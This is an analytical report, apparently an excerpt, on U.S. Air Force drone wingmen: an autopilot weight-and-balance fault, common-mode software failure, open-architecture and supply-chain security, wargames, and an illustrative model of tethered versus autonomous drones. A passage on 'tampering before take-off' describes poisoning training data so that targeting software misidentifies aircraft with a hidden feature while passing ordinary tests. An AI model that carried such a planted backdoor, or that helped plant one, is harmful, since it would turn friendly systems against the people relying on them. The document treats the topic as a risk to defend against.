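### Why a wrong weight can bring down a fly-by-wire jet

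In a fly-by-wire aircraft, a computer turns each command into movements of the control surfaces, the hinged panels that steer the aircraft. The YFQ-42A's autopilot uses non-linear inversion, according to Trimble, in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. In this method, the software contains equations that describe how the aircraft moves, and it solves them backwards. It starts with the motion it wants and calculates the control movements that should produce it. For raising or lowering the nose, a simplified version is:

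Turning effect needed from the controls = inertia × wanted acceleration of the nose − turning effect of all other forces

Most of the last term is the wings' lift multiplied by its distance from the centre of gravity. If the software has the wrong centre of gravity, it will move the controls by the wrong amount.

Suppose a 4,000 kg jet in level flight has its centre of gravity 10 cm from where the software assumes it is. The wings produce about 39,000 newtons of lift, so the software's calculation of the pitching moment is wrong by about 3,900 newton-metres. If the jet's pitch inertia is 10,000 kg·m², that error, left uncorrected, would swing the nose by about 11 degrees in the first second. These figures are illustrative and don't describe the YFQ-42A. An autopilot measures the aircraft's motion and corrects it, so small errors usually do little harm. Shortly after take-off, though, the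 aircraft is slow and close to the ground, so it has little room to correct an error.

If the software assumes too low a weight, it could instead let the aircraft fly too slowly to stay up. The autopilot limits its commands to keep the aircraft from stalling or breaking up, and David Alexander, president of General Atomics' aircraft division, told Trimble that scaling those limits with speed "gets really complicated". Because the lift available from a wing rises with the square of speed, a jet that weighs 20% more than its software assumes has a minimum flying speed about 10% higher than the software calculates.

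Weight and balance also change during a mission, as the engine burns fuel and the aircraft fires missiles. An AIM-120 weighs roughly 160 kg. Firing one mounted a metre ahead of the 4,000 kg jet's centre of gravity would move that centre back by about 4 cm. The prototype that launched a missile in November 2026 must have handled some change of this kind.

A controlling pilot could have done little to prevent the crash, because the autopilot moves the control surfaces whether or not a CCA is tethered.

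### A new autopilot with 43 flights

General Atomics has much less experience with the CCA's autopilot than with its standard one. Alexander said the standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties and 9.3 million hours, on long-endurance drones that don't manoeuvre hard. The company designed a new one for the CCA, which has to make sharp turns without overstressing itself. The new autopilot had made about 43 flights by the time Alexander spoke to Trimble at the Berlin air show.

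Even 43 flights without a crash would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the autopilot's crash rate was below about one in 14 flights. The 700,000 sorties are weak evidence about the new autopilot, because the difficult part of its job is something the old one never had to do. Alexander's comparison also counts flights rather than faults, so it doesn't show how often the standard autopilot went wrong in its early years.

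Still, the comparison helps explain the crash but doesn't fully excuse it. Calculating weight and balance is one of the oldest routines in aviation, and engineers can test it on the ground or in a simulator with thousands of combinations of fuel and weapons. The published explanation doesn't cover why they didn't catch this error there.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the response validated the decision to accept risk in testing "instead of operational risk". That is reasonable for a prototype with nobody on board, since finding the flaw meant losing one aircraft. Finding it with hundreds of aircraft in service would have been much more expensive.

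### One defect, every aircraft

Only one YFQ-42A crashed, but the others stopped flying too. Common-mode failure usually looks like this in peacetime. Once engineers suspect that every copy of a program has the same defect, the safe response is to ground every aircraft that uses it, including those that have flown without problems, so buying more of the same aircraft doesn't help.

The programme continued because Anduril's YFQ-44A has a different autopilot. An Air Force unit at Edwards Air Force Base flew several YFQ-44A sorties in an exercise the same week the YFQ-42A stopped flying, according to Defense One. Helfrich credited the use of more than one supplier for keeping the programme going.

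That protection is weaker if both types share their mission autonomy. Suppose each autopilot and each mission autonomy program independently has a 2% chance per year of a fault that grounds every aircraft using it. A fleet split equally between two types would then face the following risks.

| Fleet | Chance that everything is grounded | Chance that exactly half is grounded |
|---|---|---|
| One type of aircraft, one mission autonomy program | 3.96% | 0% |
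| Two types, sharing one mission autonomy program | 2.04% | 3.84% |
| Two types, each with its own mission autonomy | 0.16% | 7.61% |

On average, the same share of the fleet is grounded in all three cases. Varied software makes partial groundings more common and total ones much rarer. That is a good trade for an air force that needs at least some CCAs every day, but the air force has to pay for two sets of software.

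In a war, commanders might keep flying with a fault that crashed one aircraft in 43 if they were losing more than that to enemy missiles. They would have much less reason to accept a fault that made drones attack friendly aircraft, though they could still use those drones as decoys with their weapons removed. An enemy who found a shared flaw could also wait to exploit it until the first day of a major attack, while an ordinary fault is more likely to appear in routine testing.

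### Mission autonomy "sold separately"

The Air Force buys the tactical software separately from the aircraft, a practice its officials call "mission autonomy sold separately". The aircraft's manufacturer still supplies the basic flight software, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025). The two sets of software connect through a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA).

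The standard is meant to save time. Colonel John Dayton said in August 2025 that replacing an operator's control interface used to take four months and now takes less than five hours in the laboratory (Taylor, 2025, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). In February 2026, the Air Force announced that the standard worked on both prototypes. Its *Air force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes RTX Collins software flying on the YFQ-42 and Shield AI software flying on the YFQ-44. Each company's software has since flown on the other aircraft as well, according to the Air Force's public overview, *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*.

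The U.S. Air Force picked five suppliers in July 2024 (Albon, 2024, *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen*) and has six in its 2026 contract pool: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. It can buy licences from any of the six companies over six years, even those that didn't win the first production awards.

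Separating the two kinds of software also adds a safeguard, because the autopilot's limits can stop faulty mission autonomy from commanding a turn that would break the aircraft. But those limits protect the aircraft only if the autopilot has the correct weight and balance data.

### What several suppliers can and can't protect

Having more than one software supplier could help the Air Force recover from a common-mode failure. If it found a serious flaw in the main program, it could load a competitor's onto the same aircraft. The YFQ-44A has already switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's during a flight. Having a second program ready would be particularly valuable in wartime, because commanders could keep the aircraft flying while engineers repaired the first.

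But a spare program needs regular use. Testers would have to keep checking it with new sensors and weapons, and pilots would need to know how its behavior differs from the main program's. Once the Air Force has chosen a primary provider, it may be tempted to save money by neglecting the others. If it chooses Anduril, one company will supply both the mission autonomy for the whole first batch and the autopilot for half the aircraft types in it.

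Different suppliers can also make the same mistakes. The consortium behind A-GRA standardised some reference code as well as the interfaces and created a shared software development kit, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. A bug in code that all the suppliers reuse could appear in every program. Even programs written separately aren't fully independent. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs were hard for everyone. The 0.16% in the table is therefore optimistic.

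Fast updates are the other main benefit, because they give an enemy less time to exploit a flaw. But the A-GRA overview promises to send new behaviours and tactical updates to the entire uncrewed fleet "simultaneously", which would spread a mistake as quickly as a repair. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, even though CrowdStrike withdrew it in less than 90 minutes.

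The obvious precaution is to update a few aircraft first and watch for faults before updating the rest. If an update has a fault that shows up on one flight in 20, flying ten updated aircraft three times each gives about a 79% chance of seeing it at least once. Meanwhile, the rest of the fleet still has whatever problem the update was meant to fix, so waiting makes more sense for a routine improvement than for a fix to a flaw that an enemy is already using.

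### More ways in

Open standards may help attackers too. In *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025), a report on this kind of design by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), programme officials said that publicly available interfaces might help adversaries find and exploit weaknesses. An older GAO report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, warned that each of a weapon's many interfaces can be a way into it.

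The Air Force published the A-GRA standard in July 2026. An official said this gave industry the blueprints for connecting its work to weapon systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*. Foreign intelligence services may also find the documents useful, but the harm is probably modest, because a description of how two programs exchange messages reveals much less than the programs themselves. A standard shared among many contractors would also be hard to keep secret, and publishing it lets more engineers find mistakes. The codes that authenticate messages still have to stay secret.

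The number of companies is a more serious concern. If eight companies contribute software to the fleet and each has a 1% chance per year of an undetected break-in, the chance of at least one such break-in in a year is about 7.7%. A company whose software isn't on any aircraft adds little danger, so the Air Force can keep a large pool of bidders without taking on every bidder's risk. But each company that supplies software also uses tools and code from others, and those may be harder to inspect.

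### Tampering before take-off

An enemy who alters a program before it reaches the aircraft doesn't need to defeat the radio link. The enemy might make the change at the supplier, in third-party code or during maintenance. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders hid their code inside a genuine update to widely used network software, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it. The update carried a valid SolarWinds digital signature because the intruders had changed the program before the company signed it.

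That attack targeted office networks, and military aircraft software should face much stricter checks. One risk still applies, because an update channel that reaches every customer can deliver tampered software to all of them. Isolating a military network is not a complete defence either, as the malware at Creech showed.

Tampering with training data is harder to recognise. If mission autonomy learns to identify aircraft from examples, someone who changes a few of those examples could teach it to misidentify only aircraft with a particular feature. It would then pass ordinary tests, much as KataGo won almost all its ordinary games. To fix the problem, engineers would have to find the altered examples and retrain the software, because the fault wouldn't be in a line of code they could delete.

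An enemy may influence the data without breaking into any system. Air forces record foreign radars and aircraft in peacetime, and a country that knows it is being recorded chooses which signals to send. Engineers can reduce this risk by recording where every example came from and comparing several sources. They should also keep a separate set of trusted examples for testing, since a test drawn from the altered data could have the same flaw.

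Even the pilot of a tethered team might not notice tampering that had affected every drone in it, since none would stand out.

### Checking, signing and updating

Digital signatures are a standard protection for software updates. The developer uses a secret key to produce a code from the finished program, and the aircraft checks that code before accepting the program. The check fails if even one character has changed since the signing. It doesn't test whether the program is correct, so an autopilot that miscalculated the centre of gravity would pass if its maker had signed it.

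The Air Force's A-GRA overview doesn't explain how it signs or checks CCA software before an update, though its public documents describe some other safeguards. Every supplier must continuously comply with A-GRA. A companion standard for sensors and other mission equipment requires strong isolation between safety-critical and mission software. Directive 3000.09 can also require a new review when the algorithms of an approved autonomous weapon change substantially.

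The Pentagon has also revised its cybersecurity testing rules, issuing a new guidebook in June 2025 and a manual in February 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). It wants its IT organisations to adopt "zero trust" by 2027, which means verifying every user and device even inside a protected network. This can include limiting each software supplier to the code it needs, which would help contain a break-in at any one supplier. However, the Pentagon had yet to write separate zero-trust guidance for weapons.

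### What auditors and testers have found

GAO's 2026 assessment has no separate entry for CCAs, so it shows only how well the Pentagon tests weapons in general. Only four of 19 fast-track development programmes had completed key cybersecurity assessments, or planned to, before moving to their next stage, compared with three of 12 the previous year. Fewer of the largest conventional programmes were completing such assessments on time than before.

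Some programmes planned to do the tests later, which leaves less time and money for repairs. One B-52 radar upgrade was due to have two important cybersecurity tests only after production had begun. The audit used the older guidance, so it can't show whether the new manual has helped. Staffing may limit any improvement, since 40 of the 48 programmes that GAO examined in detail reported problems such as losing staff or struggling to hire them.

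The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, found a related problem with the F-35. The programme fielded no new combat capability in fiscal 2025, and the office expected there to be too few test aircraft to try the jet in realistic formations. CCAs could face the same shortage, because flaws in how several drones coordinate may not appear when one flies alone. But CCAs are cheaper and carry no pilot, so they are easier to set aside for risky tests.

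GAO also found in 2025 that none of the 20 programmes it reviewed had formally analysed the costs and benefits of an open, modular design. By January 2026, the Pentagon had carried out three of the audit's 14 recommendations. The quick integration of several suppliers' software suggests that A-GRA works as intended, but without a formal cost-benefit analysis it is hard to know whether a programme has budgeted for the extra security work.

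Emerald Flag could expose faults that appear only when several CCAs operate with crewed fighters. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it wouldn't discuss its test plans beforehand and would release "limited details" afterwards. Some secrecy is sensible, because a list of unrepaired flaws would help an enemy. But this secrecy also means outsiders may hear about a software fault only if it is serious enough to stop an aircraft flying.

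## What each design contributes in battle: wargames and a worked calculation

An air force choosing between tethered and untethered CCAs needs to know how much each adds to a battle as well as how each can fail. No CCA has fought in a war, so planners use wargames. The most detailed public ones come from the Mitchell Institute, a think tank that belongs to the Air & Space Forces Association and promotes American air power. Its games show how experienced officers and engineers would like to use the drones, but they don't measure how often links or software would fail. A simple calculation with assumed failure rates can show how much those failures might matter.

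### The 2023 game

The Mitchell Institute's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Operations* (2024) describes a July 2023 wargame about defending Taiwan in 2030. Three "blue" teams of Air Force and industry experts planned air operations, while a "red" team of China specialists looked for ways to defeat them. One blue team had to suppress Chinese fighters before an American bombing raid, another had to protect tankers and radar planes, and the third had to attack the air defences on three groups of Chinese warships. The teams planned the first two days of the war and then the following two weeks. They could choose from existing aircraft and ten imaginary types of CCA.

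*The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024) reports that all three teams sent large numbers of drones ahead of the crewed fighters to make Chinese crews reveal their positions and waste missiles on cheap targets. The teams asked for 562 CCAs for the first two days, 402 of them CCA-5s. The CCA-5 was about the size of a long-range cruise missile and carried two air-to-air missiles, but it had no landing gear, so it couldn't come back. No team chose the two most expensive designs, because the players thought that at over $40 million each, the Air Force might as well buy more F-35s.

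The Air Force isn't buying anything like the CCA-5. In the game, that drone cost $2–15 million, so 402 of them would cost $0.8–6 billion. The same number of $30 million CCAs would cost about $12 billion and use up most of the fleet planned for 2032. The teams' opening moves are therefore weak evidence of how commanders would use the Fury or the Vengeance.

The next two weeks are a better guide because the teams shifted toward drones that could land and fly again. One was the CCA-3, a stealthy aircraft that carried six AIM-120s and cost $15–40 million. In one plan, four F-22s flew with eight CCA-3s and eight F-35s flew with 16. This ratio of two drones per fighter is far below the six or seven in the industry studies that Penney cited. All the aircraft stayed within line of sight of one another, which made their radios harder to jam.

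The team fighting Chinese fighters kept humans involved even in its first wave of 110 CCA-5s. Gunzinger and colleagues call this "human-on-the-loop supervision", a term that usually means a human can veto an attack. But in their description, controllers reviewed a drone's sensor data before clearing it to fire, which is closer to approving each shot. If half of the 110 drones found targets at about the same time and each approval took 20 seconds, one controller would need over 18 minutes to review them all. Several controllers could share the work, but the plan doesn't specify how many.

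The same team debated whether a CCA should ever go on without approval. Players compared this to launching an AIM-120 with a booster, since the drone would stay in the area until it found a target or the enemy shot it down. The comparison makes the decision look easier than it is, because a pilot normally fires an AIM-120 at a particular aircraft, while this drone would have to find one and decide that it was hostile.

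For some targets, that decision might be fairly safe. The team wanted some of its CCAs to act as "aerial minefields" against the KJ-500, a large Chinese radar plane. American radar planes would stay at least 600 nautical miles (1,100 km) from the Taiwan Strait, so a drone waiting close to China would be unlikely to meet one, though it could meet an American fighter hunting the same KJ-500.

### What the players assumed about links and software

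The Mitchell Institute told players to expect jamming near the Taiwan Strait to badly degrade any radio link beyond line of sight. In a 2022 game with the same assumption, players wanted their drones to have as much autonomy as possible. A similar group in 2023 preferred "just enough" autonomy for each mission. Gunzinger and colleagues think players may have come to understand the drones' needs better.

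The 2023 players also planned to do without long links. The drones would share data over short-range radios, and one or two in each group would carry a longer-range set to reach other groups or a radar plane. Some players argued that a reliable range of 50 miles would be enough for most drones. Others thought that including every drone in such a network would cost too much. The Mitchell Institute (2025) has since proposed a similar approach for crewed aircraft, in which formations share data locally and keep fighting when an enemy cuts them off from wider networks.

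This plan works only if the short links survive. Gunzinger and colleagues describe them as inherently resistant to jamming. That is reasonable compared with satellite links, but an enemy fighter with a jammer could also get close. The red team's main reported countermeasure was firing missiles at American air bases. Nothing in the published account suggests that it deceived the drones' sensors or exploited their software. The players therefore had to plan for resistance to jamming, one of autonomy's main benefits, without facing autonomy's main danger, which is that an enemy deceives or compromises the drones themselves.

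That omission weakens Gunzinger and colleagues' recommendation that the Pentagon speed up policies that would let CCAs attack "some appropriate, validated targets" without a human in the loop. They point out that some cruise missiles already use automatic seekers to find and identify targets. That precedent is useful for attacks on warships or radars in a known area, but less so for air combat, where friendly and enemy fighters can be close together.

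### The later games

The institute's next exercise, in July 2024, focused on supplies and had more than 60 participants, with British and Australian officers observing (Mitchell Institute, 2024). *Logistics While Under Attack* (Gunzinger, 2025) reports that the players wanted many cheap CCAs that could work independently or support fighters but were "not controlled closely by their pilots". This comes close to endorsing untethered drones, but the players hadn't given up on human control, since all 11 types of CCA in the exercise had line-of-sight radios and seven could also communicate over longer distances.

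The three teams quickly ran short of drones. Together, they asked for 145% of the one-way CCAs that the institute thought might be available in 2030. One team invented a $50,000 flying munition and requested 2,000 of them, which would cost $100 million, about as much as one F-35. Three of the 11 CCA types roughly matched the missions and prices of the CCAs the Air Force is now buying, and the teams used more than 100 drones of those three types.

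The original plans could also have used up all the Air Force's air-to-air missiles in the region in less than a week, so the teams gave more of the work to drones that jammed radars or imitated crewed aircraft. This also reduces the need for a tether, because a decoy doesn't fire anything that would need a person's approval.

Another Mitchell game compared two possible fleets. "Team Doolittle" had the aircraft that current plans would provide in ten years, while "Team Mitchell" had fewer fighters but more CCAs, bombers and radar planes. The players unanimously preferred Team Mitchell's fleet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight*. But that fleet also included the new F-47 fighter, so their preference doesn't show how much the drones contributed. In April, the Mitchell Institute (2026) called for a balanced mix of crewed and uncrewed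 aircraft.

The institute's latest game, in June 2026, brought together 80 experts to plan for conflicts in Europe and the Pacific, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *How Big Should the Air Force Be?* (2026). The game's findings were due in a later report.

None of these games adequately represents the fog of war, a weakness the Air Force acknowledges in its own. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, said in November 2026 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate", even for the American side. He hopes that AI versions of commanders and operators will help (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). Fog of war includes the kind of confusion that led American crews to fire on the Tornado and the Gettysburg's F/A-18s. A game that leaves it out will probably underestimate how often a drone, or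 its pilot, picks the wrong target.

### Control from the cockpit or from a command centre

A tethered aircraft can be controlled from a cockpit or a command centre. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* argues that the best controller depends on the mission. Pilots can react quickly to what is happening around them, while a command centre can concentrate many aircraft on the campaign's top priorities.

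If two F-35s, each leading four CCAs, met more enemy fighters than expected, the flight leader could order the drones to jam and harass the enemy while the crewed jets pulled back. CSIS therefore favours cockpit control for missions that change fast, such as hunting enemy fighters or suppressing air defences. It includes close air support (attacks near friendly troops) in this group, though the best controller for those attacks may be someone on the ground with the troops.

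A command centre can see things that the pilot can't. In another of CSIS's examples, enemy fighters are heading for a radar plane hundreds of miles from a group of F-35s and their CCAs. The centre could send the CCAs to protect the radar plane, though the F-35s would then face more danger. CSIS prefers this kind of control for massed missions, such as interdiction (attacking supplies and reinforcements before they reach the front) and working with ships and ground batteries to defend a large area against aircraft and missiles.

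CSIS tested its argument on fictional campaigns against an abstract enemy, which nobody played out as wargames. It also assumed that both sides could use space and cyber systems to support their forces. This assumption is more optimistic than the Mitchell Institute's assumption about jamming, and it matters most for command centres because they depend on long-distance links.

Interdiction can tolerate a broken link fairly well, however. Staff usually choose the targets before take-off, so a drone that loses contact on its way to a bridge can still attack a target that a person selected. In a fight against other aircraft, new targets appear constantly and the drone needs its controller more, but a pilot is close enough to control it over a short link. CSIS's division of the work therefore makes sense for these missions even under heavy jamming.

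It is riskier for air defence, because the targets aren't known in advance and friendly aircraft may be flying home through the same airspace. In that role, a drone that lost contact with the command centre would need either a nearby pilot to take over or an order to hold fire. With central control, destroying a command centre could also cut off every drone it controls, whereas shooting down one fighter cuts off only the drones it leads.

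### A calculation with 16 drones

None of this work compares tethered and untethered drones numerically. The following calculation does, but its inputs are illustrative and don't come from tests.

Four fighters lead 16 drones. Each fighter has a 0.8 chance of surviving, and the link to its drones has a 0.75 chance of holding. A drone with a working supervisor counts as 1, and a drone fighting alone counts as 0.7. The enemy has a chance q of compromising a drone's software. A compromised drone counts as 0, but half the time a supervisor notices the problem and restores the drone.

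A tethered drone fights only if its pilot survives and the link holds, and the chance of both is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. On average, 9.6 of the 16 drones stay under supervision and the other 6.4 go home. Each supervised drone is worth 1 − 0.5q because half of the compromised ones recover.

Tethered value = 9.6(1 − 0.5q)

Untethered drones don't need a pilot or a link, so all 16 fight, and each is worth 0.7. But nobody can restore a compromised one.

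Untethered value = 16 × 0.7 × (1 − q) = 11.2(1 − q)

| Chance of compromise, q | Tethered value | Untethered value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 11.2 |
| 0.1 | 9.12 | 10.08 |
| 0.25 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 0.4 | 7.68 | 6.72 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 5.6 |

The two designs are equal at q = 0.25, a one in four chance of compromise, where each is worth 8.4 supervised drones. If q is lower, the untethered force contributes more. Against an unprepared enemy, q probably is lower. But the program that beat KataGo won more than 97% of its games, so an enemy that had found a similar weakness in a CCA could push q far above 0.25.

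The result also depends on how well a drone fights alone. If a lone drone were worth 0.6 instead of 0.7, the untethered value would be 9.6(1 − q), which is never higher than the tethered value. In this model, removing the tether helps only if a lone drone's value is greater than the probability that a tethered drone stays in contact with its pilot. A decoy could easily meet that condition, but a drone that has to tell friendly fighters from hostile ones might not.

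### All or nothing

The averages do not show a difference in risk. If all 16 drones run the same mission autonomy, a weakness in it can cause a common-mode failure, in which the enemy compromises all of them or none. At q = 0.25, the untethered force then has a 75% chance of being worth 11.2 and a 25% chance of being worth nothing, which gives the average of 8.4. If the enemy had to compromise each drone separately, the chance of losing all 16 would be about one in four billion.

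The tethered force is worth 9.6 on average when the shared software is sound. When it isn't, the supervisors restore half of their drones, so the force is still worth 4.8 on average. A commander who must avoid losing all the drones at once should therefore prefer the tether at q = 0.25, even though the two designs have the same overall average. This assumes the pilots notice the problem, which is harder when every drone makes the same mistake.

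If one powerful jammer can break all four fighters' links at once, the tethered force has the same 25% chance of contributing nothing as the untethered force. The tether's advantage depends on the links failing separately, so planners need to know how large an area an enemy can jam.

### When the enemy goes after the pilots

An enemy that knows the drones are tethered has more reason to shoot at the fighters leading them. The table shows how this and other changes affect the tethered force when q is 0.25. The untethered force stays at 8.4 in every case.

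| Change | Tethered value |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Pilots' chance of survival falls to 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Half of the drones whose pilot is shot down pass to another fighter | 9.45 |
| Both of the above | 8.4 |
| Link holds with a chance of only 0.5 | 5.6 |
| Link holds with a chance of 0.9 | 10.08 |

If the enemy targets the pilots, the tethered force loses a quarter of its value. Passing half of the orphaned drones to another fighter exactly offsets that loss, which is a strong argument for practising handovers. The idea has been in the programme since at least 2022, when Penney quoted Tim Grayson, then an adviser to the Air Force secretary, describing teams that could re-form during a fight under a different aircraft's control.

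The calculation probably makes handovers look easier than they would be. It uses the usual 0.75 chance that the new pilot's link holds and does not account for fan-out, even though a pilot already leading four drones would have to supervise six after taking on two more.

In this example, improving the link raises the tethered value slightly more than arranging handovers does. Increasing the link's chance of holding from 0.75 to 0.9 brings that value to 10.08. An air force could do both, but neither helps a drone that has lost every controller.

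### Drones that continue alone after losing contact

A mixed design keeps a drone tethered while it has a pilot and lets it continue alone if it loses contact. At q = 0.25, the supervised drones still contribute 8.4. The 6.4 drones that would have gone home now add 6.4 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 3.36, for a total of 11.76. That is 40% more than either of the other designs contributes.

A mixed force is also less likely to lose everything. Suppose the enemy has a 25% chance of breaking all the links with one jammer and a 25% chance of compromising all the software through one weakness. The mixed force then contributes nothing only if both attacks succeed, or if the software attack succeeds and the enemy shoots down all four fighters. If the attacks are independent, the chance of this is about 6%.

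So far, however, the calculation has treated a compromised drone as useless, when it could be dangerous. Let h be the average amount of friendly force that a compromised drone destroys while fighting alone, measured in supervised drones. Each cut-off drone then adds 0.7 × 0.75 if its software works and costs 0.25 × h if it doesn't. Letting it continue pays only if:

0.25h < 0.525, so h < 2.1

The limit depends heavily on how likely a compromise is.

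| Chance of compromise, q | Value added by continuing alone, before any harm | Harm per compromised drone at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 13.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.03 | 6.3 |
| 0.25 | 3.36 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 0.7 |

An F-35 costs roughly as much as three CCAs, so a compromised drone that shoots down an F-35 does more than 2.1 drones' worth of damage. Not every compromised drone would shoot down a friendly fighter, but if commanders valued the fighter and its pilot at 20 drones, the gain would disappear once about one in ten did. Commanders who valued the pilot's life more highly would tolerate an even lower rate.

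An enemy could also increase the danger by choosing when to jam. The calculation treats a broken link and compromised software as independent, but an enemy that knew how to fool the software would want to cut off the pilots first. If this timing raised the chance of compromise among the cut-off drones to 0.5, the harm limit would fall from 2.1 to 0.7.

In a more cautious design, a drone that loses contact could stop choosing targets and carry on as a decoy or jammer. If that made it worth 0.3 instead of 0.7, the cut-off drones would add 1.44 and bring the total to 9.84. The Air Force would get about 43% of the benefit of the riskier design while avoiding most of the harm. The cut-off drones would contribute more than under Kendall's default of flying home, though some would be shot down instead of returning.

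### What the model leaves out

The calculation covers one battle, so it assigns no value to a drone that goes home, even though in a long war that drone could fight again the next day. The 6.4 drones that lose contact cost up to $192 million in total, and bringing them back is worth a good deal to an air force that can't replace them quickly. The model therefore undervalues the tethered design, especially late in a campaign when few drones are left.

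The model overstates the tether's value in other ways, too. It assumes that supervision never does harm, but a real pilot can approve a bad shot or call off a good one. Supervising also takes attention away from flying and fighting, and the model doesn't count fighters lost because their pilots were looking at a tablet, or the fighters and pilots lost when the enemy targets the controllers. At a survival chance of 0.6, the enemy shoots down 1.6 of the four fighters on average, twice as many as before. At F-35 prices, the extra loss costs more than two drones.

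The model also assumes that each drone adds the same value. In practice, a formation may need its first jammer but gain almost nothing from a fifth. Four drones attacking from different directions could be worth more than four times as much as one. Drones that share sensor data would also lose some of the benefit of sharing when a link broke, so as more drones had to fight alone, each might contribute less.

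Exercises could replace some of the assumed numbers with measured ones. Testers can jam a link and record how often it holds, or compare how many tasks a drone completes with and without a pilot. The chance of compromise is harder to measure, because it depends on what an enemy has discovered and kept secret.
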